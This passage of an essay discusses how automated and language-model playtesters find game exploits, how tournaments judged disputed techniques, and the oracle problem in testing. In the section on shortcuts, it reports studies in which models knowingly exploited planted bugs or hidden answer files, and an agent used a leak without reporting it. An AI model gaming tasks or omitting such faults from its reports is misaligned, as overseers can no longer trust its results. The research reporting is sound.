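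TITAN completed 95 percent of its attempts at 20 tasks and found 15 bugs, while the next best automated method found 9. Four of the 15 were new to the developers. Professional testers completed every task but found fewer bugs than TITAN, apparently because they concentrated on finishing the tasks. About 30 percent of TITAN's alarms were false.

*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark of 124 bugs in 30 small games. Language-model agents built the games, and three professional testers checked the bugs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 bugs (48 percent) in up to 500 steps per game when it could read the design documents and source code. Without them, it found 44.

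These scores are not directly comparable with BugGym's because the games, bugs and models differ. GBQA scores only recall, so false reports do not lower a model's score.

### Would they notice a win that is too easy?

None of BugGym's seven bug types clearly covers an exploit. The balance type comes closest, but Maniar and Banatt define it as a quest that a player can complete through unintentionally tedious means. With a drop rate of 0.5 percent, a player has to defeat 200 enemies on average to get a quest item, compared with two at 50 percent. That resembles a hard spot. The definition doesn't cover the opposite case, in which an item that should be rare drops half the time and makes the quest too easy.

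An agent could still use the report form to describe an exploit if it expected the task to be harder. GBQA includes an example in Castle, a text adventure in which the player is supposed to find three key fragments to open the final door. Because of a bug, two fragments are enough, so the player can skip the locked storeroom, the chest with a password or the dark basement.

Jiang and colleagues class this bug as easy to discover. But in a demonstration with the design documents available, their agent found the game's other two bugs in its first session and did not find this one until its second. They do not explain why, but an agent that is trying to win has no obvious reason to combine two fragments when the rules ask for three.

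TITAN found a similar shortcut in a quest that required defeating six enemies but sometimes ended after five. Wang and colleagues attribute the discovery to the agent's less direct way of playing, such as leaving the fight to collect something and returning. Skipping one fight is a small advantage, but the bug would matter more if the sixth enemy were a powerful boss.

In both cases the game broke a numerical rule. A strategy that follows every rule but wins too often is harder to report as a bug. Under GBQA's instructions to its human reviewers, a valid bug must contradict the design specification or a clear expectation that the interface creates. The instructions exclude reports that only describe difficulty, and they class any behaviour consistent with the specification as correct. A reviewer following them would probably have rejected a report of the grain farming, unless the specification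 required farming to stop being profitable eventually.

TITAN automatically checks for crashes, stalled quests and actions that take too long. Its timer could also help find exploits if a developer set it to flag quests that finish unusually fast. A quest that normally takes 15 minutes but ends after one is worth investigating, even if the agent flagged nothing unusual.

### Reporting a shortcut or using it

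An agent built to win may take a shortcut without reporting it. In *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2026) tell their agent to finish quests in as few steps as possible. One of their examples is making a tomato salad. If a bug let the player serve the tomato without slicing it, the agent would favour that shorter route and the quest would pass the test.

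In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues measured how often models use such faults. They planted bugs in five text-based puzzles and left the faulty source code where the models could read it. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug allowed a larger disk to rest on a smaller one, which made the solution much shorter. Twelve models played each puzzle in sets of three games, and on average they used the bug in 34.8 percent of the sets.

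In further tests, five of the models were more likely to use a planted bug or open a hidden file with the answer on harder puzzles. An explicit ban on exploiting unintended behaviour made this less common but did not stop it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of a bug may have been accidental, but they also found written reasoning in which models recognised that they were cheating.

The models had no form for reporting bugs, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have reported the bugs they used. Even an agent that writes a final report may not mention a bug as a bug. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents had to learn how a game worked by experimenting, but the software accidentally revealed the names of hidden scenarios. One agent worked out from such a name that conditions would change between the two stages. It listed the name among its key findings as a clue to the answer,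 without reporting the leak as a fault.

BugGym asks agents to complete a quest and report problems, but the judge assesses only the reports they submit. If an agent used a shortcut without reporting it, the results would omit it, even though the full session record would contain it. A developer could have another model search these records for skipped steps and unusually quick wins.

An agent also has to try a shortcut to learn that it works. A good tester would use it, report it and then try it again. Repetition matters most for sweet spots, and it is now fairly cheap. At Luna's median price, 100 complete runs of Dogwood would cost about $69.

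Buddy can also turn a successful run into a script that repeats it without calling a language model. A second agent removes the exploratory steps, writes the remaining steps as a plan and corrects the plan until it works. One script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes. Maniar and Banatt built this feature to check that quests still work after an update, but a developer could also use it to count how often a suspicious trick succeeds.

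### One Pokémon at level 79

Maniar and Banatt skipped combat in their main tests because a player in Dogwood can get past a difficult fight by grinding, which means repeating easier fights until the character is strong enough. They compare this with how Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, completed Pokémon FireRed. In that game, the player raises a team of creatures that gain levels by fighting. The model raised its first creature to level 79 and used the others mainly to take the opponent's attacks while reviving the first.

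Grinding until one creature is very strong resembles a sweet spot, because the player then has little reason to build a balanced team or learn which types of attack work best against which opponents. But every step is legal, and the levels take a long time to earn. A designer might welcome grinding as a way for patient or less skilful players to finish the game.

Whether repeating easy fights for experience is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted and how long it takes. The designers may want to reduce the experience those fights give if an hour of them makes the rest of the game trivial, but they may be content to leave it unchanged if that takes 30 hours. Maniar and Banatt's example doesn't include a playing time, so it isn't enough to determine whether the strategy is an exploit.

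It is also weak evidence that a model can discover a dominant strategy on its own, because Pokémon players have long discussed this approach online. A better test would apply restricted play to an unpublished game. One agent could rely on a single creature while another used a full team, with the same limit on total experience.

Dogwood provides a little evidence against the idea that models always grind. Maniar and Banatt ran the game once with normal combat, using Astra. The character escaped a first fight with bandits with 5 of 110 health points. The agent then went back to the castle, bought a helmet and some poison to throw, hired two allies and won the second fight with 79 points left, without fighting any extra battles for experience. Maniar and Banatt left a systematic comparison of combat strategies to later work.

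### Asking for exploits directly

No study from 2026 seems to have asked a language-model playtester to find and report winning strategies that designers would not want. The closest is *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), which had models attempt speedrunning, the hobby of finishing games as fast as possible, in nine games, including Super Mario Bros., Pokémon and Civilization. Speedrunners often rely on glitches and routes that the designers never anticipated.

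In one version of the test, the model writes a complete list of inputs, one for each frame. The software replays the list and returns the number of frames it took to reach the goal, or how far the run got if it fell short. The model edits the list and tries again, up to 200 times. This is similar to the search for action sequences in FIFA 99, except that a language model chooses the changes instead of random mutation.

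No model matched a human record. The best average time was more than twice as long as the record, although some runs of SuperTux, a simple platform game, took only 18 percent longer. Starting from a working run often held the models back. In one comparison, seven models received the same slow run, and all finished within 12 percent of its time. Six of them also started from nothing, and five of those were about four to five times faster that way. A developer looking for exploits might therefore do better not to show the agent how people normally play.

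Speedrunning still scores the model only on time, so a glitch and a well-judged jump count equally if they save the same number of frames, and the model does not have to report which it used. To use speedrunning to find exploits, a developer could ask the model to list every step that seems to avoid part of the game, then check each one.

### Where the idea of intended play comes from

In BugGym, the playing agent has only the quest's text and its model's general knowledge of games. That knowledge is enough to recognize many faults. Objects should not float, for example, and a bedroom's description should not mention a key inside a closed drawer, as it does in another of Castle's bugs. GBQA's agent uses such expectations to predict what each action should do. It compares the prediction with the result and tries to reproduce any difference before reporting it.

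These expectations are less useful for identifying exploits. Guides and forums often recommend powerful tricks, so a model trained on them may classify those tricks as normal play. A model could also report a bug where a game breaks convention on purpose, for example by letting a ghost walk through walls.

The quest's text gives more exact expectations, such as three fragments or six enemies. But the text may be wrong, as in BugGym's quests with misleading directions. If a character asks for six kills and the quest ends after five, the agent can report the contradiction but can't tell which number the designer meant. Design documents can resolve some of these cases. They probably explain part of the increase from 44 to 60 bugs found in GBQA, although the agent received the source code at the same time.

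People agree well about what is a bug when they have a specification to consult. GBQA's three reviewers examined 378 possible bugs and accepted 124, with an agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. However, their instructions excluded complaints about difficulty, where disagreements about exploits are likely to arise.

BugGym's judge has an answer key, which shows what the designers intended where bugs were planted. For other reports, the judge has to infer their intent from the game's code and the record of play. The code can confirm that a report is accurate, and it sometimes contains a clear contradiction, such as a quest that requires an item the game never creates. But a drop rate of 0.5 percent looks the same in the code whether it is a typo or was chosen to make the reward rare. Similarly, in Rise of Atlantis, a judge reading the code would have found a minimum grain price and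 a market that applied it correctly.

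## How players, tournaments and developers judge disputed techniques

If the designers are available, a tester can ask them whether a drop rate of 0.5 percent is a typo. Their answer settles what they intended, but they may still keep something they never planned. Players and tournament officials also have to judge techniques that nobody designed, often without asking the designers.

### Combos in Street Fighter II

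In Capcom's arcade game Street Fighter II (1991), two characters fight with ordinary punches and kicks and special moves, such as throwing a fireball. The player performs a special move by moving the joystick in a certain pattern and pressing a button. Infil and blackadde (2017) recall in *Stop Bugging Me* that the first Street Fighter demanded such exact timing that players could hardly perform these moves.

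Capcom made *Street Fighter II* more lenient than its predecessor to help players who pressed the button too fast. As a side effect, players could also begin a special move immediately after landing an ordinary attack. Lead designer Akira Nishitani described this on Twitter in 2013, and *Street Fighter II designer opens up about the cancelling 'bug'* (Rose, 2013) reported his remarks in translation.

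A fighter who lands a punch normally needs a moment to pull back the arm, and by then the opponent may have recovered. Starting a special move skips that delay, so a second blow can land before the opponent is able to block. Players call a series of such blows a combo.

Noritaka Funamizu, a producer on *Street Fighter II*, told the magazine *Edge* in 2002 that he had discovered combos by accident, according to *Returning To Round One* (Shea, 2022). While checking for bugs in a bonus stage where the player smashes up a car, he saw that a well-timed second hit could follow the first. He thought the timing was too hard for combos to be useful, so the team left them in as a hidden feature.

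The developers Funamizu and Nishitani disagree about whether to call combos a bug, though neither claims to have planned them. Funamizu said that they were perhaps one. Nishitani said "I wouldn't call it a bug", because the team had decided to keep the effect while it was still making the game.

Combos were hidden only briefly. In 1993, Capcom released Super Street Fighter II, which counted the hits in each combo and rewarded the player for them. Designers of later fighting games built combos in from the start.

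A search program might well have flagged combos in the unfinished game. A sensible condition for unwanted behaviour would have been "a player takes a second hit without any chance to block it", and every combo meets that condition. The flag would have been correct in the sense that the designers had not intended combos. But a programmer who treated every such result as a fault would have removed what became a central part of the genre.

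Lenient controls had a more doubtful effect in a later Capcom game, Capcom vs. SNK 2. Some fighters could roll forward, and attacks other than throws passed through them as they rolled. Players could interrupt a roll in its first three frames, and if they did so with a special move, the fighter was invincible during that move for as long as a completed roll would have allowed.

Infil and blackadde say that an intermediate player who did not know this trick had little chance against one who did. But even very good players sometimes failed to perform it, and it helped several weaker characters compete, although the strongest ones benefited too. Capcom could not easily update the game after release, so tournament players had to accept the trick. Infil and blackadde think Capcom would remove it at once today, but they are not sure the game would be more interesting without it.

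They judge a glitch in Marvel vs. Capcom 3 more harshly. The game reduces the damage of each further hit in a long combo, and the glitch reset that reduction mid-combo. Teams could then kill a character with one easy routine. This strategy was dominant, so players had less reason to use the difficult and varied combos they had practised.

### The boost at DreamHack Winter 2014

In Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, two teams of five play on a map, one attacking as the Terrorists and the other defending as the Counter-Terrorists. The teams swap sides after 15 rounds, and the first to win 16 rounds wins the map.

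On 28 November 2014, the Swedish team Fnatic met the French team LDLC in a quarter-final at DreamHack Winter, a tournament with $250,000 in prize money. Each team won one of the first two maps, so the third, Overpass, decided the match. LDLC led 12–3 at half-time and won the next round. Fnatic then won 13 rounds in a row to take the map 16–13 and win the match.

Counter-Strike players often climb onto a teammate's head to see over an obstacle, which they call a boost. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Counter-Strike And Controversy At Dreamhack* reports that in Fnatic's unusual boost, one player stood on an invisible surface, where there should have been nothing to stand on, and another stood on his head. The upper player, Olof Kajbjer, could see most of the map, including where LDLC's players started each round. Dot Esports' *Following DreamHack Winter controversy, a patch will update Overpass map*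 adds that bullets could not hit a player there from certain angles.

Fnatic's coach admitted after the match that the team had known about the spot for more than two months. Rock Paper Shotgun notes that Valve asks professional teams for comments on its maps so it can remove such faults. Fnatic could therefore have reported the spot.

Reports disagree about whether the tournament's rules banned the boost. The dispute is partly about pixel walking, or standing on a tiny or invisible edge that the mapmakers did not intend as a foothold. Dot Esports wrote that day that DreamHack's rules specifically outlawed pixel walking. GameSpot's *Counter-Strike eSports Team Forfeits Victory After Using Map Exploit* said that the rules did not explicitly forbid the boost, though DreamHack had banned pixel walking at an event in 2013. Rock Paper Shotgun wrote that the latest rules were from 2013 and banned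 both pixel walking and any exploit that made textures, the surfaces of walls and objects, transparent.

The French site VaKarM offers the most convincing explanation. Its *Un règlement pour les régir tous* says the ban on pixel walking had disappeared from the rules after discussions with Valve showed that the technique was extremely difficult to define. An official might have had to open the map in Valve's map editor to check whether a boost broke the rule. Nathan Schmitt, an LDLC player, tweeted that night that DreamHack allowed pixel walking but did not allow seeing through textures. He would have gained from a rule against pixel walking, so his statement that there was none is probably reliable.

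Rock Paper Shotgun and GosuGamers' *DreamHack admins rule Fnatic's Overpass boost illegal, Fnatic retaliate* (2014) report how the tournament dealt with the boost, and GosuGamers' *Latest update removes Fnatic boost from Overpass* reports what Valve did afterwards:

| When | Who decided | Decision | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the match | DreamHack officials | Fnatic may use the boost | None reported |
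| That night, after LDLC protested | DreamHack officials | The teams replay the second half from 12–3 | Seeing through textures |
| Later that night, after Fnatic complained about a boost by LDLC | DreamHack officials | The teams replay the whole map | Both teams used transparent textures and an "immortal bug" |
| The next morning | Fnatic | It withdraws from the tournament | Respect for the community and the other teams |
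| Five days after the match | Valve | It removes the boost from the map | None reported |

The officials spent about six hours on LDLC's protest, according to PC Gamer's *The biggest stories from CS:GO's DreamHack 2014 tournament*. In their final ruling, they treated both teams' boosts alike, regardless of how much each had affected the score. Replaying the whole map would also have erased LDLC's nine-round lead. Fnatic withdrew after a furious reaction from players and spectators, so LDLC did not have to replay the map and went on to win the tournament.

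VaKarM argued that people were angry because the boost went so much against the nature of the game, and that they would not otherwise have complained about the grounds for the ruling, transparent textures and pixel walking. Many commonly used positions would also be illegal if officials looked only at how players reached them. VaKarM therefore wanted tournaments to judge a boost by its effect. It recommended a rule from another event, EMS Cologne, which forbade players to stand on teammates only when this let them look over a wall or ceiling in a way "that should not be allowed according to map design".

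That rule covers future maps, unlike a list of banned spots. However, officials must work out what the map's designers wanted, and during a match they have to guess.

Valve could settle the matter without defining pixel walking, because it only had to change one place on one map. It also put up a sign there telling players not to climb over the railing. Similarly, once EA changed the shoulder challenge in FC 27, nobody had to decide whether players who pressed the button repeatedly were cheating.

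Tournament officials still have to rule on techniques that the developer has not dealt with. At the IEM Rio Major in 2022, players from GamerLegion lifted a teammate towards a lamp on the same map, and he surprised an opponent from Cloud9. The commentators said they had not known this was possible. The rulebook forbade the intentional use of "any bugs, glitches, or errors", but the organiser, ESL, declared the boost legal, as Miter reports in *ESL breaks silence over GamerLegion's controversial Overpass boost at IEM Rio Major*. ESL gave no reason in its published statement. The ruling shows at least that officials could treat a boost as ordinary play even when it was new to nearly everyone watching.

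### What speedrunners mean by "glitchless"

Speedrunners can avoid some of these arguments about whether a glitch is fair by keeping separate rankings, called categories. In one category, runners may use any glitch that saves time, while in another they have to play more or less normally. When a run uses a glitch, speedrunners only have to decide which category the run belongs in.

The second kind of category is often called "glitchless", and its rules have to define what a glitch is. In *you can't just ban all "unintended game behavior"*, the blogger apriiori (2025) writes that the term has no consistent technical definition and probably shouldn't have one.

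The rules for NieR: Automata, an action game about androids, show how complicated this gets. The community calls the category "Glitchless a.k.a. lessGlitch", and the list of permitted techniques in Mytherium's *Glitchless FULL RULES* explains the joke. It includes:

- warping to another place by dying or by reloading a saved game
- skipping phases of certain boss fights
- cancelling or skipping any dialogue
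- the Skype Glitch, with some conditions on how a runner starts it
- interrupting an animation with the self-destruct command, in three specified ways

The last entry restricts a command that the designers put in the game on purpose. Runners may combine it with a heavy attack in mid-air if they are playing one of two characters, tap it to bring the character to a standstill, or hold it to keep their momentum while falling. Because the rules include the word "strictly", runners may not use the command to cancel animations in other ways. The glitchless category therefore restricts a normal command, although it permits a technique with "glitch" in its name.

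The runners worked out this list among themselves in an online chat, and anyone who wants to change it has to propose the change there. The list records what they accept in a fair comparison of times. It does not follow from the designers' intentions, since the designers probably did not plan for players to use death as a way to travel.

Other communities have used different grounds. In the forum thread *What (specific things) are considered glitches in glitchless categories?*, a runner quotes rules that allow the suspension glitch because it often happens by accident, players commonly accept it, and the developers have confirmed that they will not remove it. As with combos, the developers' later approval counts for more than how the technique originated. The rules in *Glitchless Ruleset Changelog + Discussion* allow interactions that a casual player could reasonably come across. A change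 to those rules takes effect only after three runners have completed runs under the same version.

A list also has to cover tricks that nobody has found yet. In *Glitch-Restricted rules* for the role-playing game Gothic, Saradoc warns that a trick is not automatically allowed because the rules don't forbid it. Runners should ask before using one that is neither on the permitted list nor in an earlier approved run. Crash Team Ranking's *Glitchless Ruleset* explains that players of Crash Team Racing Nitro-Fueled at first had only a category without major glitches, because they did not know enough about the smaller ones. They added the stricter glitchless category four years later.

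An administrator of TASVideos, a site for speedruns made with software tools, thinks a definition of a glitch doesn't have to be completely objective as long as it makes sense to the people involved. Such a definition is reasonable for a hobby in which people who dislike the rules can propose another category, but it would have been less useful at DreamHack, where only one team could advance to the semi-final.

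### Sirlin's case for using whatever works

David Sirlin, a game designer and former tournament player, makes the best-known argument against unwritten rules in *Playing to Win*, a book for people who want to win competitions. He argues that a competitor may do anything the game and the tournament's rules allow.

Sirlin calls players who follow rules of their own invention "scrubs". A scrub loses to a throw or a repeated kick, decides that the move is unfair, and wants the tournament to ban it. As Heaton (2014) summarises Sirlin's objection in *Why you should read Playing to Win by David Sirlin*, scrubs try to make the world match their rules when they could be working out how to counter the move. Sirlin is criticising players who believe they are trying to win while they obey restrictions their opponents never agreed to, not people who play for fun.

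This argument is strong because nobody can tell at first whether a technique will ruin a game. A move that looks unbeatable in its first week may have a counter that players will find only if they keep losing to it. Infil and blackadde give an example from Street Fighter Alpha 2 that supports this. Alex Valle had found an attack that opponents could not block unless they were already blocking low, and he kept it largely secret until he met John Choi in a tournament final. It hit Choi several times before he realised what was happening and used it on Valle in the same set of games.

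Sirlin accepts a ban only if it is enforceable, discrete and warranted. A ban is enforceable if officials can tell when someone has broken it, and discrete if it forbids something with an exact boundary. It is warranted only if the tactic dominates the game so completely that little else is worth doing, which excludes tactics that are merely strong or annoying.

Akuma, a hidden character in Super Street Fighter II Turbo, illustrates the first two conditions. A tournament can ban him, and everyone can see whether players have obeyed. A rule against throwing "a lot of" his air fireballs would be useless, because players and officials would disagree about how many that is. In *Playing to Win*, Sirlin insists on this exactness only for rules about what players do inside the game. He says other tournament rules can and must leave room for judgement.

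He is equally strict with organisers who write a bad rule. If a rule bans camping (waiting in a safe position) for three minutes, he advises players to camp for two minutes and 59 seconds. He thinks the organisers should then write a better rule that fixes the underlying problem.

A general ban on pixel walking fails by these standards because Valve and the tournaments could not say exactly what it covered. A ban on the one spot Fnatic used would have been easy to state and enforce, and it was probably warranted. Fnatic might have won some of those 13 rounds anyway, since Overpass favours the defending side, but a defender who can see most of the map and is partly immune to bullets leaves the attackers very few options.

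But such a ban would have helped only in later matches. Nobody could have written it before Fnatic revealed the spot, and the officials still had to decide what to do about the match the team had just won.

### What players owe to the spirit of the game

The opposing view is that players in a match rely on more than the written rules, because a rulebook can't list faults its writers don't know about. On this view, both teams have agreed to test who aims, plans and works together better. A team that knowingly wins by exploiting a flaw in the map takes the prize without passing that test. It also spoils the contest for spectators and for its opponents, who prepared for a different game.

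The same dispute exists in the card game Magic: The Gathering. Modern Nexus compares Sirlin's book with an essay by the player Brian Braun-Duin, *When Playing to Win Is a Loss*. Braun-Duin argues for sportsmanship and criticises angle shooting, the use of technicalities to gain an advantage.

Tampere University's *Manners maketh player* describes how professional Counter-Strike players have sometimes made "gentleman's agreements" not to use certain bugs that are too subtle for a tournament to ban. Players can make such an agreement as soon as someone discovers a bug, and it doesn't need an exact definition if they all understand what it covers. But if a team breaks the agreement, the organisers can do nothing, because the team has broken no rule. A newcomer may not know that the agreement exists.

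People also disagree about what the spirit of a game is. *BM'ing, throwing, bug exploiting, and other forms of (un)sportsmanlike behavior in CS:GO* (Irwin and Naweed, 2019) describes how spectators defend and dispute different views of what is unsportsmanlike, based on 50 hours of online observation and interviews with some of the spectators. Street Fighter II is a good example for Sirlin's side. In 1991, a player could have argued that combos were against the spirit of a fighting game because they took away the chance to block. If tournaments had agreed, they would have banned a technique that players came to love.

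Still, Sirlin's argument depends on opponents having the time and means to respond, which LDLC lacked. Valle and Fnatic both saved a secret technique for an important match, but Choi could copy Valle's within minutes. Fnatic's boost worked only from the defenders' side of the map, and LDLC was attacking throughout the second half. Even if its players had understood the trick immediately, they could not have used it unless the match had gone to overtime.

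## Ways to define unintended play, and where each fails

A search program needs a test for unintended play that it can apply to thousands of plays, whereas tournament officials can argue about one trick for six hours. Software researchers call the difficulty of writing such tests the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) covers 694 publications on test oracles and related subjects from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with checking software against a formal specification, and only 56 with what to do when no automatic oracle is available.

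Barr and colleagues compare every oracle with an imaginary one, *G*, that always gives the right answer. They then define two properties of a real oracle, *D*:

*D* is sound if everything that *D* accepts is acceptable according to *G*

*D* is complete if *D* accepts everything that is acceptable according to *G*

A test for unintended play is sound if it misses no exploits and complete if it never flags good play. A test that flags all play is sound, and one that flags nothing is complete, but in general no test is both.

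Nobody can know *G* except in trivial cases, though Barr and colleagues mention the view that human judgement could count as correct by definition. This view suits games, because an exploit is a strategy the designers did not want. But a designer cannot judge every play a program tries, so the program needs a substitute for that judgement. Each of the six substitutes below misses some exploits and flags some good play.

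### It breaks a written rule

For this test, someone turns statements from the design documents into checks on the game's state. Chan and colleagues note that designers usually write down general rules for how much a game's results should vary. Denzinger and colleagues add rules about events that should happen only in certain circumstances. For example, if a door should open only for a player with the key, a search can look for a way to open it without the key.

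A program can also skip the search and put the game directly into the state that a rule concerns. Luo and colleagues describe GameGen-Verifier, which does this and then checks what happens. On 100 generated web games, its best version matched 92.2 percent of experts' labels, compared with 58.8 percent for a method that had to cover the whole specification. However, a fault found this way may not be an exploit, since ordinary play might never reach that state.

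Defining unintended play as play that breaks a written rule would have missed the endless grain farming in Rise of Atlantis, which followed every rule. It would have flagged combos in Street Fighter II if someone had written that players must always have a chance to block. Written specifications also fall out of date quickly, when they exist at all, as Barr and colleagues observe.

A written rule can guide a search if the program can measure how close a playthrough came to breaking it, such as by a character's distance from a forbidden area. Without such a measure, the rule can only be used to sort the results.

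### It is unrealistic

Testers can compare a sports game with the real sport, using match statistics or the opinion of someone who knows the sport well. Denzinger and colleagues write that the old saying "a corner is half a goal" was no longer true of professional football but was definitely true of FIFA 99. A tester with statistics on real corners could have flagged the game's corner kicks without knowing which defender was at fault.

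Differences in success rates can guide a search towards the least realistic situations. A person has to judge whether a single play looks realistic, so this test can only sort the results after the search. It would also miss the kick-off goal in FIFA 18, which looks like ordinary football.

Strict realism would flag many well-made attacks, because video game matches are short and designers have to make scoring easier than it is in reality. If professional soccer matches average 2.7 goals in 90 minutes, a 12-minute match at the same rate would average 0.36 goals, or about one goal every three matches. In fantasy games, actions such as casting a fireball often have no real counterpart to compare with.

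### It succeeds too often

The program repeats a play many times and compares the play's success rate with a limit set by a designer. This test guides a search well because the program can measure success on its own.

Kato, Yoshida and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds*, propose limits that account for both how often a fault occurs and how much damage it does. Suppose one trick appears in half of all matches and raises the user's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, while another appears in 5 percent of matches and raises it by 40 points. Averaged over all matches, the first adds 1 point and the second adds 2, so the rarer trick is the more urgent problem.

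Chance makes results near the limit uncertain. A play that scores in 85 of 100 runs exceeds an 80 percent limit, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so its true rate could be 78 percent. Kato and colleagues cite research in which developers of machine-learning software dealt with unstable test results by relaxing their limits. A game developer who does this will get fewer false alarms but miss more of the weaker exploits.

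The Calgary group's limit of 80 goals in 100 runs would miss the weakness that the Alberta group found in FIFA 99's corner kicks. It would also flag a tap-in to an empty net, which should almost always succeed. Separate limits for each kind of chance would solve both problems, but someone would have to decide how often each kind should lead to a goal.

### It is too simple for what it wins

This test comes closest to the idea of a sweet spot. It compares what a play gains with how hard it is to perform, so it needs data on how reliably people can enter the inputs. One way to combine the two is

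success in a player's hands = chance of entering every input correctly × chance that the play then works

Suppose two plays both score 60 percent of the time when the player makes no mistakes. The first has two inputs that players get right 99 percent of the time, so it scores in 0.99² × 0.6 = 59 percent of attempts. The second has twelve inputs that players get right 90 percent of the time, which gives 0.9¹² × 0.6 = 17 percent. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that any mistake ruins the play.)

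A search could try to maximise this number. Chan and colleagues' fitness function already favoured short sequences, but length is a crude measure of difficulty, because two inputs that need exact timing can be harder to perform than ten that don't.

The test could miss the invincible roll in Capcom vs. SNK 2, because even very good players sometimes failed to perform it. It might also flag the preparations that let Maniar and Banatt's agent win its second fight with the bandits in Dogwood. Buying equipment and hiring allies take a few simple steps and bring a large reward, but the designers presumably wanted players to learn to prepare for a fight.

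### It departs from how people normally play

A program can learn from recordings of human play how likely people are to take each action in a given situation, then flag plays they would be very unlikely to attempt. Collecting the recordings is the main expense. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019) presents testers that imitate people. Luo and colleagues report that this research used 427 recordings as its standard of comparison.

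A search could reward unlikely play, but pressing buttons at random is also very unlike normal play, so the search would have to reward success as well.

A test that learns normal play from recordings of players misses an exploit once it becomes popular. If thousands of players score from the kick-off in the recordings, the test learns to treat this as normal play. Daikon, a tool that Barr and colleagues describe, has a similar weakness. It checks candidate rules against runs of the software and keeps those that no run has broken, so a fault present in every run can become part of the rules.

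Recordings of professional testers aren't necessarily a safer guide to intended play. Butt and colleagues cite a 2014 talk in which the developer Michał Madej said that a game's testers hadn't reported certain bugs because they were using them as tactics.

The test would also flag legitimate inventions, such as GamerLegion's boost at the Rio Major.

### An expert rejects it on sight

The last test is to show a designer a replay and ask whether the play was intended. The designer does not have to explain the answer, so this test can catch faults that nobody thought to describe beforehand.

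Having a designer judge each run is too slow to guide a search directly. Denzinger and colleagues' search for corner kicks made 200 runs per generation. If a designer needed ten seconds per run, judging one generation would take 33 minutes without a break.

Barr and colleagues describe ways to reduce this effort, such as removing unnecessary steps from a test and making its inputs look familiar. In one of the experiments they cite, people judged computer-generated text faster and more accurately after a language model had helped make it readable. A game tester could likewise remove pointless movements from a play before showing it to a designer.

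An expert has no reason to object to a single near-post goal in FC 27, because the problem was how often those shots went in. The expert might also reject a shot from close to the goal line in NHL 26 if they don't know that Leon Draisaitl is famous for taking such shots.

### Comparing two runs

All six tests judge one kind of play at a time. Metamorphic testing, which researchers introduced in 1998, instead compares related runs of a program whose correct result is unknown. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing trained policies, defines a metamorphic relation for a program *P* and inputs *x* and *y* as

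*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) ⟹ *r*ₒ(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*))

If the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that recognises cats. It is hardly possible to describe a cat completely, but a picture of a cat still shows a cat when it is rotated.

In Rise of Atlantis, the relation could be that a settlement with more grain pays less for the next load. A tester would sell the same load to a settlement with 100 units in store and to one with 1,000. If both paid the minimum price of one gold piece, the relation would fail. The test would expose the cause of the endless farming even though nobody had specified the correct price of grain or thought of farming as a strategy.

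In a football game, mirroring every position from left to right should not change the chance of scoring. Because results vary, the tester has to compare success rates over many runs. If corners from one side score 40 times in 100 and mirrored corners from the other side score 5 times in 100, luck is not a plausible explanation. In hockey, the tester would also have to switch the shooter's handedness and the goalie's catching hand. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a republication of the original proposal, acknowledges that the method generally requires knowledge of the subject.

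A metamorphic relation can guide a search for the pair of runs that breaks it most severely. But as *Gimitest* points out, satisfying such relations is necessary, not sufficient, for a program to be correct. For example, a corner-kick exploit that works equally well from both sides passes the mirror test.

A plausible relation can also be wrong. "Adding a defender never makes scoring easier" can fail because a defender can block the goalkeeper's view, and a player who shoots past that defender has done nothing unintended.

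### Exploits in lists of bugs

Luo and colleagues distinguish lists of known kinds of bugs, or taxonomies, from oracles, because a taxonomy only names the kinds of faults to look for.

None of the 63 categories in Butt and colleagues' taxonomy is called "exploit". Their examples of exploits are spread over several categories:

| Example | Category |
|---|---|
| Creating money from nothing in an auction house (Global Agenda) | Action When Not Allowed |
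| Killing any boss instantly by using certain weapons in a certain order (RuneScape 3) | Multiple Action Inconsistency |
| Passing through an obstacle (Mass Effect) | Faulty Obstacles |
| Killing strong enemies with one attack (League of Legends) | Too Easy, and also Action When Not Allowed |

The League of Legends bug appears in two categories because one describes its effect on the game's difficulty and the other describes what it wrongly let the player do. Fnatic's boost in Counter-Strike could go under Invalid Information Access, which includes seeing through walls.

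An exploit that consists only of legal moves, such as the kick-off goal, fits best under Too Easy. That category has no test for what is too easy, and Butt and colleagues call such terms "incredibly subjective". They count poor balance as a fault because the game then behaves in ways its designers did not expect. But they also say they built the taxonomy around what users expect, and the two can conflict, since a player who has scored from a hundred kick-offs expects the next one to work too.

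Butt and colleagues left out sources that described only flaws at the design stage. This makes sense for a list of faults in finished software, but it excludes some of the sources most likely to discuss games whose rules work as written and still produce a bad result.

### Why nobody can write the full list in advance

Designers know more about what they want than they have written down. Barr and colleagues describe the human tester as the last source of this unwritten knowledge, which includes informal expectations and norms. People often notice an expectation only when something violates it. Fuchs and colleagues had to change their program's record of goals after agents scored in NHL 26 without a shot.

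Expectations also change. Kato and colleagues attribute this to updates, balance changes and new player habits. They contrast games with self-driving cars, where a tester can count violations of fixed traffic rules.

Barr and colleagues separate two kinds of change. When developers add a feature, testers can keep the old oracle and extend it. When developers change their minds about existing behaviour, the new oracle has to contradict the old one for at least one play *a*:

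*D*(new)(*a*) ≠ *D*(old)(*a*)

If a patch lowers the success rate of a certain shot from 60 to 30 percent, a test that treats the previous version as correct will report the repair as a fault. Someone who knows the change was deliberate then has to update the test by hand.

Members of a team may also disagree, as two of Street Fighter II's developers did about whether combos were a bug. A company may need more than one list for the same game, as with FC 26's Competitive and Authentic settings.

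### Learning the definition from verdicts

A possible reply is that the list need not exist in advance. Designers could judge plays as a search finds them, and a program could learn the definition from their verdicts:

1. A search finds some successful plays.
2. A designer watches them and marks each one as acceptable or unwanted.
3. A learning program looks for measurements that separate the two groups, such as success rate, number of inputs or distance from goal.
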